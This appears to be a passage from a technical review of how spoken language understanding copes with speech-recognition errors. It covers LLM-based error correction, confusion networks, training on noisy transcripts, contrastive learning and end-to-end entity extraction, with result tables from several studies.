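Tests can also overstate how well a language model corrects recognition errors. If the test sentences are on the web, the model may have seen them in training and could restore them from memory. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (Hao, Amooie and colleagues, 2026) checked for this in West Frisian, which has about 400,000 speakers. One test set used public sentences, mostly from Wikipedia. For the other, four people read 203 unpublished sentences, about half from a storybook with no electronic version and the rest written for the study.

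The recogniser produced its five best transcripts of each recording, and GPT-5.1 used them to write a corrected one. The "best of five" column shows what the WER would be if someone always picked the most accurate of the five.

| Test sentences | No correction | Best of five | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 13.5 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Unpublished | 21.1 | 18.0 | 13.8 |

WER fell by 34% on the public sentences and 35% on the unpublished ones, so memorised text is unlikely to explain the gain. GPT-5.1 also beat the best of the five transcripts, which means it often supplied words that none of them contained. It improved 55% of the unpublished sentences and made 7.5% of them worse.

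Gains were much smaller for other combinations of language and model. Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, hardly changed the Frisian transcripts. On clearly read English audiobooks, Fang and colleagues reduced WER only from 3.82% to 3.64% with GPT-4o. The Frisian recogniser was trained on only 5.5 hours of transcribed speech, so it probably left many errors that a strong language model could fix.

### Passing on alternative words

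The right word is sometimes among the recogniser's alternatives but not in its top transcript. Here is a small word confusion network for part of the restaurant request, with invented probabilities:

| Position | Most likely | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in (1.00) | | |
| 2 | lester (0.55) | leicester (0.40) | less (0.05) |
| 3 | for (0.90) | four (0.10) | |
| 4 | three (0.60) | free (0.40) | |

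The top transcript is "in lester for three". An understanding model that receives the whole network and a list of cities can choose "leicester" instead of "lester".

In *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning*, Everson, Gu and colleagues (2024) wrote such networks as plain text so that ordinary language models could use them. They separated the alternatives with a bar and dropped those with a probability below 0.3. The example becomes "in lester|leicester for three|free". The format can't show that a word may be absent.

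On the human recordings in ATIS, where the WER was 8.4%, GPT-3.5 identified the right intent for 84.6% of requests when given the top transcript and 85.0% when given the network, a difference of about three of the 809 requests. The recogniser's alternatives also limit how much this approach can recover. Always choosing the most accurate transcript in the n-best list would have raised accuracy to 86.0%, compared with 88.1% on clean text.

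Smaller models did not improve. The 560-million-parameter version of BLOOMZ fell from 66.8% to 64.3%, and the 3-billion-parameter version stayed at 73.6%. On questions in a synthetic voice, networks raised GPT-3.5's share of exactly correct answers from 43.0% to 44.7% when the prompt included a worked example, but lowered it from 36.5% to 35.3% without one.

Extra words can also cause the model to answer wrongly. GPT-3.5 answered one question correctly from a perfect transcript but wrongly from the network, which contained several wrong alternatives. When more than about 70% of the words were wrong, the top transcript alone gave better results than the network. Many recognisers also don't make their alternatives available.

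Models newer than GPT-3.5 may make better use of alternative transcripts. In the Frisian study, Hao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 five transcripts but did not test it with only the top one, so the benefit of the other four is unknown.

### Training on transcripts with errors

An understanding model can learn to handle recognition errors if its training examples contain them. The usual method is to transcribe recordings with a recogniser and keep the correct intents as labels. Training this way adds no delay when the system is in use. *Contrastive and Consistency Learning for Neural Noisy-Channel Model in Spoken Language Understanding* (Kim, Hwang and Jung, 2024) measured the effect on SLURP's human recordings with RoBERTa and three recognisers. The table gives intent accuracy, and the last column adds the paper's own method, which trains the model to represent a clean sentence and its ASR transcript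 similarly.

| WER | Trained on clean text | Trained on ASR transcripts | With the team's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 82.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| 44% | 64.7 | 77.7 | 81.5 |
| 56% | 51.0 | 70.5 | 73.1 |

RoBERTa trained on clean text scored 96.4% on clean transcripts. Relative to that score, training on ASR transcripts recovered 43% of the loss at a WER of 56%, and the more elaborate method recovered another 6%. At a WER of 24%, training on ASR transcripts recovered 19% and the more elaborate method another 7%. The model gained most where the transcripts were worst, but about half of the loss remained there.

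The test set makes accuracy on clean transcripts look unusually high. It contains only requests for which five models trained on clean transcripts all predicted the given label, so it leaves out requests that are ambiguous even without recognition errors.

Training on ASR errors can also lower accuracy on clean text. On another set of smart-home commands, RoBERTa's accuracy on clean transcripts fell from 100% to 93.4% after training on ASR transcripts. The team's method scored 99.2%.

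Training on errors also helped in the LAUG and Bangla tests described earlier. Even crude errors can help. *Multimodal Audio-textual Architecture for Robust Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) reports gains from corrupting a third of the words in 30% of the training sentences, without imitating how words sound. The gains were largest when the model also received the audio.

### What happens when the recogniser changes?

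Different recognisers make different mistakes, so a model trained on one recogniser's errors may not handle another's well. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Speech Noise Injection for ASR Generalizable Spoken Language Understanding*, tested this on three ASR-GLUE tasks. They trained BERT on text with simulated errors and tested it on transcripts of the human recordings.

A standard error generator is trained on sentences that one recogniser got wrong, so it mostly corrupts words that this recogniser often mistranscribes. Jung and colleagues instead picked words at random to corrupt and used their pronunciation to find plausible replacements, such as "queue" for "cue". This also puts errors in words that the original recogniser usually gets right.

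| Training text | QNLI, high noise | SST-2, high noise | RTE, high noise | RTE, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.2 | 79.1 | 45.8 | 78.6 |
| Standard errors, different recogniser | 71.0 | 80.9 | 46.4 | 60.7 |
| Standard errors, same recogniser | 74.0 | 84.0 | 53.6 | 60.7 |
| Random choice of words, different recogniser | 76.9 | 82.4 | 56.6 | 60.7 |

On QNLI, standard errors added 3.8 points when the recogniser stayed the same but only 0.8 when it changed. The new method added 6.7 points despite the change. It also did better than the standard errors in a test on real conversations from DSTC10, where a model had to find the passage that answered a user's question. The model ranked the right passage first 66.4% of the time, up from 57.1%.

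The RTE results are weaker evidence because the test appears to be small. The scores are consistent with 168 items, so the new method's 3-point lead over training with the same recogniser would be five more correct answers.

The new method reduced the gap between RTE scores on clean and high-noise text from 33 points to 4, but 18 points of that reduction came from a lower score on clean text. A service whose users mostly speak in quiet rooms could therefore perform worse with it.

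### Phonemes and contrastive training

Phoneme-BERT receives phonemes, the units of sound in a language, alongside the words. "Leicester" and "Lester" have the same phonemes, so the model can learn that the two spellings may mean the same city. Chang and Chen (2022), in *Contrastive Learning for Improving ASR Robustness in Spoken Language Understanding*, compared Phoneme-BERT with contrastive training, which needs only text.

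Contrastive training starts with pairs, each consisting of a clean transcript and the ASR transcript of the same recording. The model turns every sentence into a vector, and training moves the two vectors in each pair closer together and away from the rest. The loss, which training tries to minimise, is

L = −(1/2N) Σ log [ exp(s(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(h, h′)/τ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | The number of pairs in a training batch, which makes 2N sentences |
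| h | The vector of one sentence; the outer sum takes each of the 2N sentences in turn |
| h⁺ | The vector of its partner, the other transcript of the same recording |
| h′ | The vector of any other sentence in the batch, including the partner; the inner sum covers all of these |
| s | Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones |
| τ | The temperature, 0.2 here; a lower value magnifies differences in similarity |

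In a batch of two pairs, for example, the clean sentence "book a table in leicester" might have a similarity of 0.3 to its partner, "book a table in lester", and of 0.2 and 0.1 to two sentences about music. Dividing these by 0.2 and taking exponentials gives 4.48, 2.72 and 1.65. The partner's share of the total is 0.51, so the sentence contributes −log(0.51), or about 0.68, to the loss. If training raises the partner's similarity to 0.8, its share rises to 0.93 and the sentence contributes only 0.08.

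After this stage, Chang and Chen fine-tuned the model to identify intents. Their full method also teaches the model to represent requests with the same intent similarly, and trains it partly on its own earlier predictions to limit the effect of wrong labels. All the models in the table, including the plain RoBERTa, were fine-tuned on ASR transcripts. SLURP contains human speech, while these versions of ATIS and TREC6 (a set of questions to classify by type) use synthetic voices.

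| Model | SLURP, Google | SLURP, wav2vec 2.0 | ATIS | TREC6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 83.97 | 68.05 | 94.53 | 84.08 |
| Phoneme-BERT | 83.78 | 68.24 | 94.83 | 85.96 |
| Contrastive training, ordinary fine-tuning | 84.51 | 69.66 | 95.02 | 85.20 |
| Full method | 85.26 | 70.31 | 95.10 | 86.36 |

Phonemes helped on synthetic speech but made almost no difference on human speech. This was only a partial test of the idea because a program derived the phonemes from the ASR transcript, not the audio, so if the recogniser writes "less time" for "Leicester", the phonemes are wrong too. Phonemes still raised accuracy from 34.4% to 36.6% on the worst wav2vec 2.0 transcripts.

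The full method gained 1 to 2 points on human speech with either recogniser, though the study did not train on one recogniser's errors and test on the other's. Little of the gain depends on the contrastive loss described above, since removing it lowered accuracy on Google's transcripts by only 0.1 points.

One weakness is that the loss treats every other sentence in the batch as unrelated. *ML-LMCL* (2023) points out that this pushes apart sentences with similar meanings, such as "book a table in leicester" and "reserve a table in leicester". It proposes an extra term to counter this. The method also needs clean transcripts of the recordings, which cost money to make.

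Huang and Chen had earlier applied a related idea to single words, training ELMo to give similar vectors to words that a recogniser confuses, such as "fair" and "fare". Continuing ELMo's training on text from the same task raised intent accuracy from 93.3% to 94.3% on ATIS's human recordings and from 77.9% to 87.7% on synthetic SNIPS recordings. Also training it on the confusable words raised accuracy to 95.7% on ATIS and as much as 89.6% on SNIPS, a further gain of less than 2 points on each.

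### From audio straight to entities

An end-to-end model can mark entities as it transcribes. *End-to-end named entity extraction from speech* (Ghannay, Caubrière and colleagues, 2018) added special characters to a recogniser's alphabet, so that it output an opening symbol for the entity type before each name and a closing bracket after it. On French broadcasts, the model detected which types of entity occurred better than a pipeline did (F1 of 0.69 against 0.65), but it did worse when the words also had to be right (0.47 against 0.50).

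*End-to-end Named Entity Recognition from English Speech* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger advantage for its end-to-end model, with an F1 of 0.90 against 0.80 for a pipeline. But that model used a language model whose training text included the test sentences and their entity marks. Without the language model, its F1 was 0.27, so the comparison is weak evidence of how it would perform on new speech.

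*On the Use of External Data for Spoken Named Entity Recognition* (Pasad, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made a more careful comparison on the European Parliament recordings. Both systems started with 15 hours of entity-labelled speech, then received more speech without entity labels. The table gives F1 on the development set.

| Additional training data | Pipeline | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 68.1 |
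| 500 hours of speech | 74.4 | 77.5 |
| 500 hours of speech with transcripts | 77.7 | 82.2 |

The same text tagger scored 86.0 on clean transcripts, which have no recognition errors, and the best end-to-end model came within 4 points of that score.

The pipeline did better at first because its tagger, DeBERTa, had already been trained on a huge amount of written text. To give the end-to-end model some of the same benefit, the researchers ran the tagger on the transcripts of the additional speech and trained the end-to-end model to produce the tagged text from the audio. The end-to-end model also made fewer false detections, and the pipeline was about four times as likely to include extra words in an entity, as in "only thirty three" for "thirty three".

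The pipeline could probably have done better. It used the additional speech only to improve its recogniser, and its tagger never trained on ASR transcripts, although doing so is one of the easiest remedies. The end-to-end model's gains also require hundreds of hours of transcribed speech from the setting where the product will run, which few teams have.

The choice between a pipeline and an end-to-end model may matter less for intents. On synthetic SNIPS recordings, Kim and colleagues' pipeline reached 98.72% accuracy, against 98.65% for the best end-to-end model they list. The difference is less than one utterance in the test set of 700.

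In the 2025 and 2026 studies described earlier, models that take audio directly mostly did better than pipelines, but the studies measured slots, dialogue states and completed tasks, not named entities. Unlike Pasad and colleagues, none of them gave both designs the same additional speech. None trained the pipeline's understanding model on recognition errors before the comparison, either.
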